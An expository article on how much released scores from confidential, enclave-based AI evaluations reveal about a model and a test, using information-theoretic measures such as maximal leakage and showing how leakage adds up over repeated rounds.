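# Measuring and limiting what released AI evaluation scores reveal over repeated tests

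## Confidential evaluation and what its results can give away

A confidential AI evaluation is a test of an AI model in which the model's owner never sees the test questions and the tester never sees the model's inner workings. Specialised hardware has made such tests possible by running the model on the questions while keeping both hidden. The test must still release a result, such as a score, a grade or a pass or fail. That result reveals a little about both the model and the test, and each repeat can add to what earlier results revealed. Information theory offers ways to measure the amount revealed in bits, so the two parties could agree to limit it.

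Suppose that two rivals, perhaps companies or perhaps governments, want to settle whether a new model can help with cyberattacks. One holds the model and the other holds a private test of hacking skill. If the first rival hands over the model, the second can copy it. If the second instead sends its questions to the first rival's computers, the first can record them and train its next model on the answers. In every evaluation before 2026, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, one side had to accept one of these risks. (OpenMined is a nonprofit that builds privacy software, and PySyft is its main product.)

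### What an enclave hides and what it lets out

A secure enclave removes most of that risk. It is a protected environment inside a computer chip, which encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory so that even the company that owns the machine cannot read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software running inside the enclave. Each party checks that this fingerprint matches the software it agreed to, a step called attestation, before sending in its model or its questions. Some trust is still necessary. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that the protection would fail if the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer colluded.

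The Millionaire's Problem, a classic puzzle from cryptography, shows how the result of a confidential computation can reveal private information. Two millionaires want to know who is richer without disclosing their bank balances. They load an enclave with a program that takes in both balances, outputs who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Even if the enclave works perfectly, a millionaire with 10 million who hears that the other is richer learns that the other has more than 10 million. If she could rerun the program with false balances of her choosing, she could halve the remaining range each time. After ten runs, she would have narrowed her rival's fortune to about a thousandth of the original range.

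Under the usual definitions in cryptography, a computation is secure if each participant learns only the output and what can be inferred from it and their own input. The definitions don't limit how much can be inferred. Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, examined how much average salaries reveal, using the example of a series of studies of the gender pay gap in Boston. With only two participants, each can calculate the other's salary by doubling the average and subtracting their own. With more participants, the average reveals less about each salary. For realistic salaries, Baccarini and colleagues found that the average removes less than 5% of the uncertainty about one person's pay once at least five other honest people contribute, and that reducing the loss to 1% takes 24 such people.

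A confidential evaluation involves only one model and one test, and the tester knows the test, so whatever the tester infers from the score is about that model. However, a score is much harder to work backwards from than a two-person average. A score out of 100 can take only 101 values, and an enormous number of different models would produce the same one, so nobody could rebuild a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts, often billions of them) from a single score. The concern is that 101 values are enough to reveal smaller secrets, such as whether a model is past some threshold of ability.

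*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes input privacy from output privacy. Input privacy lets other people process your information without seeing it, and the paper lists secure enclaves among the tools for it. Output privacy means that whoever receives the result cannot work backwards from it to the inputs. Designs for confidential computing mostly offer input privacy. The *UN Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (2023) defines input privacy as a guarantee that the party doing the computing cannot access or derive any input, but exempts any value "specifically selected for disclosure". Similarly, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal to build such guarantees into AI hardware, would have a device assure both parties that only the final result of the evaluation reaches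 the other.

### The two secrets and who can infer them

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe what each side has reason to hide. For the developer, they list the weights, the architecture (the model's internal layout), the training methods and data, the procedures by which the model generates its answers, and the details of its safeguards. Most of the reasons are commercial, though details of safeguards would also help people who want to get around them. A developer may also want to hide exactly how capable or large the model is. Together, these make up the *model secret*.

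The *test secret* is what the evaluator wants to hide: the questions, the answers and the grading rules. A developer who has the questions can train on them, and some questions, such as those about cyberattacks, may be dangerous in themselves. Even the choice of metric can be worth hiding. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who measures only the share of real cases that a classifier catches. A developer who knew this could raise that number at the expense of the classifier's performance in every other respect. They compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars had software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and let the emission controls underperform the rest of the time.

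The holder of one secret is often best placed to infer the other. A tester knows how hard the questions are, so it can learn more about the model from a score of 60% than an outsider can. The developer knows what the model is good at. If the model is strong in chemistry and weak in biology, a surprisingly high score suggests to the developer that the test leans towards chemistry. Sending the score only to the tester would deny the developer that hint, at least until the tester makes a visible decision based on it, such as approving the model for release. It would not protect the model secret from the tester. Publishing the score protects neither secret and also reveals the score to competitors.

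Better hardware cannot remove all of this conflict. Bucknall and colleagues describe a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs something the other wants to keep private. An enclave can largely solve that problem for weights and questions, because the tester can get a score without seeing the weights. But the tester runs the test to learn how capable the model is, and the developer may want to hide that too. The parties then have to decide how much the tester may learn about the model's capabilities.

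### A pass/fail example

A small example with invented numbers can define the terms. Here the *secret* is whether a model is large or small. An *observer* is anyone who sees the results and tries to infer a secret from them. This observer starts by giving each size a probability of 50%, and these starting probabilities are the observer's *prior*. The two parties run the test in an enclave and let out only the word "pass" or "fail". The *release* is whatever leaves the evaluation on purpose, and a *round* is one confidential evaluation followed by one release.

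Suppose a large model would pass a test nine times in ten and a small model three times in ten, with the result depending on chance in the questions and the model's answers. Information theorists call a table of these probabilities a *channel*. It gives the probability of each possible release (here, pass or fail) for each possible value of the secret (here, the model's size).

| Secret | Pass | Fail |
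|---|---|---|
| Large model | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Small model | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If the model passes, the observer's probability that it is large rises to 75%, or 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3). If it fails, the probability that it is small rises to 87.5%. Before the round, the observer would have guessed right half the time. Guessing "large" after a pass and "small" after a fail raises that to 80%, and the common measures of leakage are based on this kind of improvement.

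How much a result helps an observer depends heavily on the observer's prior. An observer with access to the same channel might already be 95% sure that the model is large, perhaps because of its price. A fail would lower that figure to 73%, but "large" would still be the better guess, so this observer would guess "large" whatever the result and be right exactly as often as before. The same release can therefore help one rival a lot and not help another guess the model's size at all. The developer usually does not know which kind of rival it is dealing with.

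If the tester draws fresh questions and the model passes again, the first observer's estimate rises from 75% to 90%, provided that luck in the two rounds is independent.

The same scheme applies to keeping the test secret. The developer becomes the observer, and the rows of the table become possible facts about the test, such as that it includes or does not include chemistry. A realistic table would also need columns for any other possible outcomes, such as the tester reporting "inconclusive" or the developer blocking a result's release, because these may also reveal information.

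### The 2024 and 2026 pilots

Organisations have twice tested enclaves for AI evaluation together. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the first trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. OpenMined ran it in 2024 with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, and the AI company Anthropic. The trial put no real secrets at risk, because GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's unreleased models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential tests. Both sides reviewed and signed the code, which then ran in an enclave on an NVIDIA H100, a processor for AI work. Only the researcher who had started the job received the results. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring files and running the computation took 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The researcher could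 also see the model's full architecture, which would be a serious flaw with a proprietary model, and the team listed it as something to fix.

In the second pilot, both sides had real secrets to protect. Google DeepMind announced it on 27 August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that the consortium MLCommons maintains. The prompts had been held in reserve, and no model had processed them before. The Singapore AI Safety Institute tested the same model on its own private prompts, which were designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. According to OpenMined, neither tester could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see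 the prompts or the responses.

The technical report on this pilot, *Double Blind Evals*, acknowledges some gaps in the guarantee. AVERI knowingly accepted that parts of Google's code were closed to inspection, and the pilot relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the attestation. These gaps concern information that might leave the enclave against the parties' wishes.

The report is less clear about what information was meant to leave the enclave. Its overview diagram shows the evaluator receiving aggregate metrics, after which the parties shut the enclave down. But the section on the experiment says that AVERI encrypted and decrypted the prompts and outputs, and that its staff evaluated the outputs. An aggregate metric might be a single percentage for the whole test, while the outputs are the model's full answers, from which a reader can learn what the model knows, how it writes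 and exactly which requests it refuses. Perhaps the diagram shows the general design and the later section describes what happened in this one trial. Releasing the outputs would probably have done Google little harm, because Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was already public and anyone could collect its answers, but it could matter a great deal for a model that its developer has not released.

AILuminate's ordinary practice is closer to the diagram. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes an official test that uses 12,000 private prompts per language and produces public safety grades, one overall and one for each type of hazard.

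The technical report does not limit how detailed a result may be or how often the parties may repeat a test. Under its procedure, the parties choose whether one or both of them receive the result, and both must approve the code before anything runs. If one side keeps part of its code hidden, a list of permitted functions stops that part from sending data out of the enclave. A developer could use these rules to limit the detail of results by refusing to approve any code that outputs more than a pass or a fail. In the 2024 pilot, the researcher had to submit explicit policies on outputs along with the code. But neither team estimated how much its results gave away.

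Score leakage, as in the pass/fail example, is what an observer can infer from a result that the parties meant to release. It differs from contamination, in which test questions get into a model's training data and inflate its later scores. It also differs from a side channel, through which someone learns about the computation from traces that nobody meant to release, such as its running time or the timing of messages between processors. Engineers can address contamination and side channels by building better enclaves, but even a perfect enclave would not reduce score leakage, because the parties intend to release the score.

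No published trial has measured or limited score leakage in a confidential AI evaluation, so most of the relevant evidence comes from information theory, experiments on ordinary models and tests, public leaderboards, and other fields that have had to ration what they disclose. To set a limit, two parties would need to know how much one release leaks and how leaks add up when they test the same model again or a new version of it. They would also need to agree on a total limit, even though each has reasons to want a different one.

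## Measuring what one released score reveals

In the pass/fail example, the result raised an observer's chance of correctly guessing the model's size from 50% to 80%, a factor of 1.6. The base-2 logarithm of 1.6 is 0.68, so the release leaked 0.68 bits. On this scale, one bit doubles the chance of a right guess, two bits quadruple it, and zero bits leave it unchanged.

This measure, *min-entropy leakage*, comes from Geoffrey Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009). It compares the observer's chance of guessing the secret in one try before and after the release. Before the release, that chance is the largest probability in the observer's prior. After it, the chance is the largest probability in the observer's updated beliefs, averaged over all possible results. Min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the later chance to the earlier one.

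To work it out by hand, multiply each row of the channel by the prior probability of that row's secret, pick the largest number in each column, and add those numbers up. With even odds, the "pass" column then contains 0.45 for a large model and 0.15 for a small one, and the "fail" column contains 0.05 and 0.35. The largest numbers are 0.45 and 0.35, which add up to 0.80. The same test leaks different amounts to observers with different priors:

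| Prior that the model is large | Right guesses before | Right guesses after | Min-entropy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 0.68 bits |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 0.26 bits |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 bits |

A developer needs a figure that holds for every prior its rivals might have. *Maximal leakage*, which some papers call min-capacity or Bayes capacity, is the largest min-entropy leakage that any prior could produce. It has a simple formula:

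maximal leakage = log₂ (the sum, over all possible results, of the largest probability in that result's column)

In the pass/fail channel, the largest probabilities are 0.9 for a pass and 0.7 for a fail, which add up to 1.6 and again give 0.68 bits. The formula works because each number in the weighted table is at most the largest prior probability times the largest entry in its column. The chance of a right guess after the release is therefore at most the chance before it times the sum of the column maximums. An observer who considers every secret equally likely reaches that limit.

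An observer may care less about the secret itself than about something that depends on it, such as what the model cost to train. In *An Operational Measure of Information Leakage*, Issa, Kamath and Wagner considered every fact that depends on the secret, including those that depend on it partly by chance, and calculated the largest factor by which a release could raise the chance of guessing any one of them. The logarithm of that factor is again the logarithm of the summed column maximums. In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018), Issa, Wagner and Kamath showed that the figure stays the same if the observer picks the fact after seeing the result or gets several guesses. So a release with a maximal leakage of one bit can at most double anyone's average chance of guessing anything about the secret.

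### Why Shannon's measure can mislead

Bits are most familiar from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. There, *entropy* is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify an unknown value, and *mutual information* is how much that number falls when the observer sees a result. For the pass/fail test with even odds, the mutual information is about 0.30 bits, less than half the min-entropy leakage.

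Smith compares two short programs to argue against using mutual information to measure how much of a secret leaks. The secret is a whole number stored in 80 bits, and every value is equally likely. The first program prints the whole secret if it is a multiple of eight, and otherwise prints "1". The second always prints the last 11 bits of the secret. The mutual information between the secret and the output is 10.17 bits for the first program and 11 bits for the second, so by this measure the two are about equally bad, with the second slightly worse.

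But an observer of the first program learns the entire secret one time in eight, while an observer of the second must still guess 69 bits, which would succeed about once in 590 quintillion tries. Mutual information doesn't reflect this difference because it averages the one time in eight when the first program reveals everything with the seven when it reveals almost nothing. Min-entropy leakage is about 77 bits for the first program and 11 bits for the second.

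Counting the average number of guesses an observer needs would not fix this because, as Smith pointed out, that average can be extremely large even when the observer has a good chance of being right on the first try. Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of course slides built around Smith's paper, says that any measure of leakage should be zero when nothing leaks and otherwise match the actual security risk. Shannon's measure meets only the first requirement. An evaluation would have the same problem as Smith's first program if it reported "no concerns" for most models and printed a full diagnostic log for the rest.

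*Shannon capacity* is the largest mutual information that any prior could produce. For the pass/fail channel it is also about 0.30 bits. Classically, it is the most information per use that someone can send reliably through a noisy channel by using it many times and correcting errors. Issa and colleagues showed that it counts only facts about the secret that an observer can reliably reconstruct, so it underestimates leakage to an observer who is willing to make guesses that may be wrong.

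Shannon capacity is still the right measure when someone is sending a message on purpose. If a dishonest engineer made a model spell out part of its training recipe through a long series of passes and fails, and could not control the noise in the test, Shannon capacity would give the rate at which the message could get through. Maximal leakage is never smaller than Shannon capacity, so a limit on maximal leakage also limits this rate. The two measures are equal when the result involves no chance.

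### Counting the possible results

The column formula requires the channel, which is the probability of every score for every possible value of the secret. Nobody knows these probabilities for a real model and a real test. Estimating leakage from data is also hard. According to Issa and colleagues, the number of samples needed grows without limit as the rarest value of the secret becomes rarer.

A cruder limit requires only the output set, the full list of values a release can take. Each entry in a column is a probability, so the largest is at most 1. If there are *n* possible results, there are *n* columns, and their maximums add up to at most *n*. Maximal leakage is therefore at most log₂ *n*.

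A score reaches this limit if it involves no chance and if every value on the list is the score of some possible model. Every column then contains a 1, so the column maximums add up to exactly *n*. The column maximums also cannot add up to more than the number of rows, because each row adds up to 1. A secret with three possible values can therefore never leak more than log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, however detailed the report.

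The limit holds even if the tester's code is hostile. Suppose the code ignores the test questions, reads the model's weights directly, searches for the most damaging yes-or-no fact it can find, and prints "pass" if that fact is true. This changes the numbers in the channel and determines which bit leaks, but the channel still has two columns, and a channel with two columns can leak at most one bit.

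That guarantee holds only if the list includes every outcome the observer can distinguish. If the tester can report "inconclusive" and the developer can block a result, there are four possible outcomes and the limit is two bits. Other details the observer can notice, such as error messages, file length and release time, add more outcomes. If hostile code could print "pass" or "fail" and choose which minute of an hour to do it in, it would have 120 possible results and could leak 6.9 bits.

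| Format of the result | Possible results | Most it can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit |
| Pass, fail, inconclusive or blocked | 4 | 2 bits |
| One of five bands | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Whole-number percentage | 101 | 6.66 bits |
| Percentage with one decimal place | 1,001 | 9.97 bits |
| Right or wrong on each of 1,000 questions | 2^1,000 | 1,000 bits |

The jump in the last row is the most worrying, because a list of right and wrong answers adds about 990 bits, compared with only 3.3 for an extra decimal place. Such a list usually reveals well below 1,000 bits, since models tend to get the same easy questions right and many patterns never occur, but the parties would need evidence about the channel to claim a lower number. Report cards fall in between. One that grades each of ten hazards on a five-band scale could leak up to 23 bits.

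Releasing the model's answers can reveal far more than releasing a score. Models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a 500-token answer from a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could reveal up to 8,300 bits. It therefore matters whether evaluators in a pilot like the one with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite receive a percentage or the model's outputs.

The number of questions can matter as much as the format. A 20-question test has only 21 possible totals, so the score reveals at most 4.39 bits, no matter how many decimal places the tester prints.

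### What rounding and noise change

Rounding a score cannot increase leakage, because anything calculated from a result alone leaks no more about the secret than the result does (the *data-processing inequality*). Rounding from one decimal place to a whole percentage lowers the limit on leakage from 9.97 bits to 6.66, and sorting the percentages into five bands lowers it to 2.32.

Noise reduces leakage by shrinking the largest probability in each column. If the enclave flips a pass/fail result with probability *p*, for *p* up to one half, Issa and colleagues give the maximal leakage as log₂ (2(1 − *p*)). Flipping one result in ten reduces the leakage from 1 bit to 0.85, and flipping one in four reduces it to 0.58. It reaches zero only when *p* is one half. Replacing half of all results at random with "no result" reduces the maximal leakage no further than flipping one in four, to 0.58 bits.

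For a whole-number percentage, rounding and noise can be equally effective. Rounding to the nearest five leaves 21 possible scores, so the limit is log₂ 21, or 4.39 bits. If the enclave instead adds a random whole number from −2 to +2, each equally likely, there are 105 possible results, but the largest probability in each column is one fifth. These probabilities also sum to 21, so the limit is the same. Both methods change the score by at most two points. Rounding has an advantage over repeated tests because it gives the same answer each time, whereas fresh noise can average out.

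The random choice of questions in an ordinary test also adds noise to the score. Suppose the secret is the model's true success rate, and the tester draws 100 fresh questions, each of which the model gets right with that probability. In the column for a score of 60%, the largest probability is for a model whose true rate is 60%, and the same pattern holds for the other scores. The largest probabilities for all 101 possible scores add up to about 13.2, so the score leaks at most 3.7 bits about the true rate instead of 6.66. With 1,000 questions, the limit is 5.3 bits instead of 9.97.

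A developer should be careful about claiming that discount, though. It applies to someone who wants to know the model's general ability and does not know which questions came up. The tester does know, and if the model always gives the same answer to the same question, the score contains no randomness. The full limits in the table apply to facts about the model beyond its average ability.

### Which bits matter

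The main objection to these measures is that they count bits without accounting for what the bits are about. A rival may learn from one bit whether a model can find unknown flaws in software, which could be all the rival wanted to know, while ten bits about which poems the same model prefers would probably be worth nothing.

In *Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions*, Chatzikokolakis, Alvim and colleagues (2013) define a more general measure, *g-leakage*. It uses a *gain function*, which assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each pair of a guess and a true secret. The function can give full value to an exact answer and partial value to a near miss, or reward the observer for getting one important part of the secret right. Before the release, the observer picks the guess with the highest expected gain. After the release, the observer picks the best guess for each possible result,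 and the expected gains of those guesses are averaged over the results. The g-leakage is the base-2 logarithm of this average divided by the expected gain before the release. If the function gives 1 for an exact guess and 0 for anything else, g-leakage equals min-entropy leakage.

Their example is a database of 1,000 users, each with a random 10-bit password, and a program that reveals the password of one randomly chosen user. Someone who wants the whole database learns 10 bits out of 10,000. Someone who wants the password of one particular user learns 1.016 bits out of 10 on average, because the program will probably reveal somebody else's. Someone who wants to break into just one account, no matter whose, learns all 10 bits they need.

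Gain functions also show how the pass/fail test could matter to the rival who was already 95% sure that the model was large, even though the min-entropy leakage is zero. Suppose a small model with these abilities would mean that the developer had found a much cheaper way to train, so that correctly guessing "small" would be worth 19 times as much to the rival as correctly guessing "large". A correct "small" then has a gain of 1, and a correct "large" has a gain of 1/19. Before the test, either guess has an expected gain of 0.05. Afterwards, the rival guesses "large" on a pass and "small" on a fail, which raises its expected gain to 0.08. This is an increase by a factor of 1.6, so the test leaks 0.68 bits to this rival.

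No other non-negative gain function could have produced a larger figure, because g-leakage is at most the maximal leakage for every prior and every such function. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues call this the "Miracle" theorem. The proof again replaces every probability in a column with the column's maximum. This cannot lower the column's expected gain, which becomes the maximum times the best expected gain without the release. Adding up the columns gives the result.

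The theorem also covers secrets that seem unrelated to the test. In an old puzzle, someone knows that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman, so that person can work out his height from published statistics about Lithuanian women. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues take up this puzzle in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* and prove that such indirect leaks can't exceed the capacity of the original channel, even if nobody discovers the connection until later. A developer worried that a score might someday reveal its computing budget, for example, can rely on the same limit.

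So the parties do not have to agree on which bits matter before they agree on a limit. But they may still prefer one release to another that leaks the same number of bits. For example, one program might reveal a secret completely one time in eight, while another always reveals everything except the last three bits. Their min-entropy leakage is almost identical. An observer with three guesses would do better with the second program, because it always narrows the secret to eight candidates. An observer who is heavily penalized for a wrong guess would prefer the first, because the observer can tell when it has revealed the secret.

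### What a limit in bits does not cover

A limit in bits caps the factor by which an observer's chance of guessing a secret can rise, which may be a poor guide to harm. Alvim and colleagues give the example of a chance that rises from 2^−1000 to 2^−700, which is a leak of 300 bits but leaves the secret safe. A rise from 50% to 100% is a leak of only one bit, but the observer then knows the secret. Looking only at the difference can mislead too. A rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001 seems far more serious than one from 0.4 to 0.7, though both add 0.3. Alvim and colleagues tentatively suggest that a leak is significant only if both the ratio and the difference are large.

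For AI evaluations, I'd put the point in terms of the type of secret.

A limit of a few bits protects a secret with many possible values, such as the exact size of a model or the list of questions in a test. It protects a yes-or-no secret much less, because a single bit is enough to reveal it. If an observer is already 95% sure of the answer, just 0.07 bits can remove the remaining doubt.

When the stakes are in money, the difference matters more than the ratio, because a rival can compare it with the cost of an attack. Alvim and colleagues found that, for a known prior, the largest possible difference is the average distance that the observer's beliefs move. In the pass/fail example, an observer with even odds moves by 25 percentage points after a pass and 37.5 after a fail, an average of 30 when weighted by the chance of each result. If the best and worst outcomes of any decision differ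 by $100 million, the test is worth at most $30 million to that observer. For the observer who starts at 95%, it is worth at most $5.7 million.

The theorem also does not cover observers who can lose by guessing wrong. Suppose a rival can either bet on the model's size, to win or lose its stake, or decline to bet. With even odds, its expected gain before the test is zero. After the test, it is right 80% of the time and expects to win 0.6 of its stake. The ratio of the second gain to the first is infinite, even though the test leaks only 0.68 bits by every measure the theorem covers.

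### Leakage from the result actually seen

All of the figures so far average over the results that might have come out, but the parties to a real evaluation see only one result, and it may be an unusually revealing one. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, propose a measure for single results. *Pointwise maximal leakage* is the base-2 logarithm of the largest factor by which a particular result raises the probability of any value of the secret. Unlike maximal leakage, it depends on the prior:

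| Prior that the model is large | Result | Chance of that result | Pointwise maximal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Pass | 60% | 0.58 bits |
| 50% | Fail | 40% | 0.81 bits |
| 95% | Pass | 87% | 0.05 bits |
| 95% | Fail | 13% | 2.43 bits |

A pass/fail result can leak at most one bit on average, but a single result can leak more, as in the last row. There, a fail raises the observer's probability that the model is small from 5% to 27%, a factor of 5.4, while a pass raises the probability that it is large by a factor of only 1.03. Weighted by how often each result occurs, these factors average 1.6, the same as for the observer with even odds.

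Two channels can therefore have the same maximal leakage and carry quite different risks. Saeidian and colleagues compare two channels that each have a maximal leakage of one bit, for a secret with three equally likely values. In the first, every result leaks exactly one bit. In the second, one result reveals the secret completely, and it occurs a sixth of the time. *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (2026) warns that average measures can severely underestimate the risk when rare results like this reveal so much.

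If a score involves no chance, rarer results leak more. Suppose an observer expects one model in a thousand to pass a very hard test. A pass then leaks almost 10 bits, while a fail leaks about a thousandth of a bit. This is awkward for safety testing, where tests are often designed to find the rare result.

One remedy is to merge rare results with common ones before releasing them. If every result meets some limit on pointwise leakage, merging or rounding the results cannot break that limit. But merging can break a weaker guarantee, that leakage will stay below the limit with some high probability. Saeidian and colleagues construct a channel that leaks 0.26 bits five times in six and 2 bits the rest of the time. Merging its four results into two makes every release leak 0.42 bits, so the guarantee of 0.26 bits five times in six no longer holds. They propose a stricter definition that still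 holds after merging, and *Information Leakage Envelopes* (2026) addresses the same problem.

Blocking the most revealing results is a less reliable remedy, because the observer can learn from which results are missing. For example, if a developer blocks every fail and releases every pass, the observer can infer that a missing result is a fail.

The parties might also want a limit on what each result reveals that holds for every prior. *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (Zarrabian and Sadeghi, 2024) gives the formula, which is the logarithm of the largest ratio between two probabilities in the same column. Privacy researchers call this measure local differential privacy. In the pass/fail channel, the largest ratio is 0.7 / 0.1, which gives 2.81 bits. For a score that involves no chance and can take more than one value, some probabilities are zero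 and the largest ratio is infinite, so rounding alone can never provide such a limit.

Adding noise can guarantee a limit on what a result leaks, as long as every result remains possible for every model, but it makes detailed scores useless. Suppose the parties want no result to leak more than two bits about the true score, whatever the observer believed beforehand. For a pass/fail result, the enclave would have to flip one result in five. For a whole-number percentage, a standard method is to add geometric noise, which makes larger errors less likely but never impossible. To meet the same limit, the average size of the noise would have to be about 72 points on a 100-point scale.

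## How leakage adds up when the same model is tested again

In the pass/fail example, an observer who started with even odds could use one result to guess the model's size correctly 80% of the time. If the tester runs the test ten times on the same model, with fresh questions each time, that figure rises to 98.8%.

Adding up the leakage from each round gives an upper limit on the total leakage, and sometimes this is the only limit the parties can work out. However, it can be far too high. For example, ten rounds of 0.68 bits add up to 6.8 bits, but a secret with only two possible values holds one bit.

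### Why the sum is a safe limit

Suppose the first round leaks at most *a* bits, and the second leaks at most *b* bits whatever the first one returned. The probability that a given secret produces a given pair of results is

P(first result | secret) × P(second result | secret and first result)

Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the sum of the column maximums, and each pair of results now has its own column. Replacing each factor with its largest value for any secret cannot lower a column's maximum. After this replacement, the second factors add up to at most 2^b for each first result, and the first factors add up to at most 2^a. The column maximums therefore add up to at most 2^(a+b), so the two rounds together leak at most *a* + *b* bits. Repeating the argument covers any number of rounds.

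*Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Sibson Mutual Information* (Wu, Issa and colleagues, 2021) states this bound for rounds that are independent once the secret is fixed. The proof above also covers a tester who picks each test after seeing the earlier results.

However, the parties cannot safely add up leakage figures calculated for one particular prior, because the total leakage can exceed their sum. For the rival who was 95% sure that the model was large, each round alone leaks zero bits. But two fails in a row would change that rival's mind, so two rounds together leak 0.02 bits. Maximal leakage avoids this problem because it allows for every prior.

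Each round's leakage figure must also hold given everything released before it. Suppose the enclave flips a fair coin, reverses the verdict if the coin lands heads, and releases the resulting verdict. Neither this release nor a later log of the coin flip reveals anything about the original verdict by itself, but together they reveal it. Counting the possible values of each release avoids underestimating the leakage, since a release with two possible values can leak at most one bit no matter what came before.

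Engineers who defend against timing attacks use similar sums. *Mirage* (2026) defends against attackers who time a language model's server to learn about other users' prompts. It adds up the Shannon capacities of the attacker's queries. *Maximal Leakage of Masked Implementations* (2023), which concerns cryptographic devices, also derives a bound that grows in proportion to the number of queries.

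Calculating the total leakage exactly is often impractical. Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016), in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*, point out that the combined channel grows exponentially with the number of rounds. For ten scores reported as whole-number percentages, the full table would have more than 100 quintillion columns. They instead derive limits on the total leakage from the separate rounds.

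### Why the sum is often far too high

The pass/fail test is small enough to calculate exactly:

| Rounds | Sum of single-round figures | True maximal leakage | Right guesses, starting at 50% | Right guesses, starting at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 bits | 0.68 bits | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | 1.36 bits | 0.78 bits | 86% | 96.5% |
| 5 | 3.39 bits | 0.92 bits | 94.4% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 6.78 bits | 0.98 bits | 98.8% | 99.6% |

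The second round adds only 0.10 bits because it mostly repeats what the first one revealed. As with a single release, total leakage about a secret with *M* possible values cannot exceed log₂ *M* bits, which is one bit here. Wu and colleagues call the additive bound "weak" because the sum generally grows without limit with more rounds, while the true leakage stays bounded.

A simple rule is to estimate total leakage as the sum of the leakage from each test or the size of the secret, whichever is smaller. This helps most with small secrets that the parties can name in advance, such as whether a model is past a threshold.

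It helps much less with the model as a whole. If ten rounds test ten different skills, each with a noiseless pass or fail, and the model could have any combination of them, the rounds leak exactly ten bits in total because nothing overlaps. Kawamoto and colleagues formally distinguish these two situations as channels that share one input and channels with separate inputs. A developer worried about everything a rival might learn would have to add up the full leakage from every round that tests something new.

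### Three ways to spend ten rounds

Total leakage can depend heavily on which questions the tester chooses. Suppose a model's capability has 1,024 possible levels, which the observer considers equally likely. The level is then a 10-bit secret. If the tester has ten pass/fail rounds, each can leak at most one bit, so the sum over rounds and the size of the secret both limit total leakage to at most 10 bits.

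Suppose first that the test is noiseless and the tester uses the same threshold every time, say level 513. The model then gets the same verdict in all ten rounds. There are only two possible records, ten passes or ten fails, so the leakage is one bit. The observer's chance of naming the exact level rises from 1 in 1,024 to 2 in 1,024.

The tester may also move the threshold after each result. If the model passes at level 513, the next threshold is 769, and if it fails, the next is 257. Each round halves the range of possible levels, as each false balance did for the millionaire. Ten rounds reduce 1,024 levels to one and leak all 10 bits.

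The tester could not do this with thresholds chosen in advance. Ten fixed thresholds divide the levels into 11 groups, so the results leak at most log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits. Ten questions fixed in advance would reveal all 10 bits if the tester could ask about each digit of the level written in binary. Threshold tests cannot answer such questions, so the tester has to adapt the thresholds to get all 10 bits from ten tests. A developer who insists on one fixed threshold cuts the leakage from 10 bits to one.

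The third case keeps one threshold but adds noise. Each round draws fresh questions, so a model near the threshold sometimes passes and sometimes fails. If the rounds are independent and the pass probability stays the same, the observer can learn only from the number of passes, not their order. There are 11 possible totals, from zero to ten, so the limit is again 3.46 bits.

Ten noisy rounds can reveal more than ten noiseless ones. Without noise, the ten results show only which side of the threshold the model is on. With noise, a model just above the threshold might pass 55% of the time and a much stronger one 99% of the time, so the number of passes also shows roughly how far the model is from the threshold.

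The maximum is lower than 3.46 bits because the same model's total varies by chance. A total of seven passes out of ten is most likely for a model that passes 70% of the time, and even that model gets it only 27% of the time. Adding the largest probability for each of the 11 totals gives 4.66, so ten independent runs of any pass/fail test leak at most log₂(4.66) ≈ 2.22 bits. In *Tight Bounds on Information Leakage from Repeated Independent Runs*, Smith and Smith (2017) study limits of this kind for channels whose probabilities are unknown.

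Suppose the pass probability rises evenly from 0 for the lowest level to 1 for the highest. Ten runs then leak about 2.2 bits, and a hundred leak 3.7. Quadrupling the number of runs adds about one bit, because the error in the estimated pass rate halves. Coming within half a bit of the full 10 bits would take roughly a million runs. *Binomial Channel*, which studies the same set-up using Shannon capacity, shows that the prior that maximizes the information from *n* runs puts all its weight on a limited number of pass rates. The lower bound on that number grows like the square root of *n*, and the upper bound grows like *n*/2.

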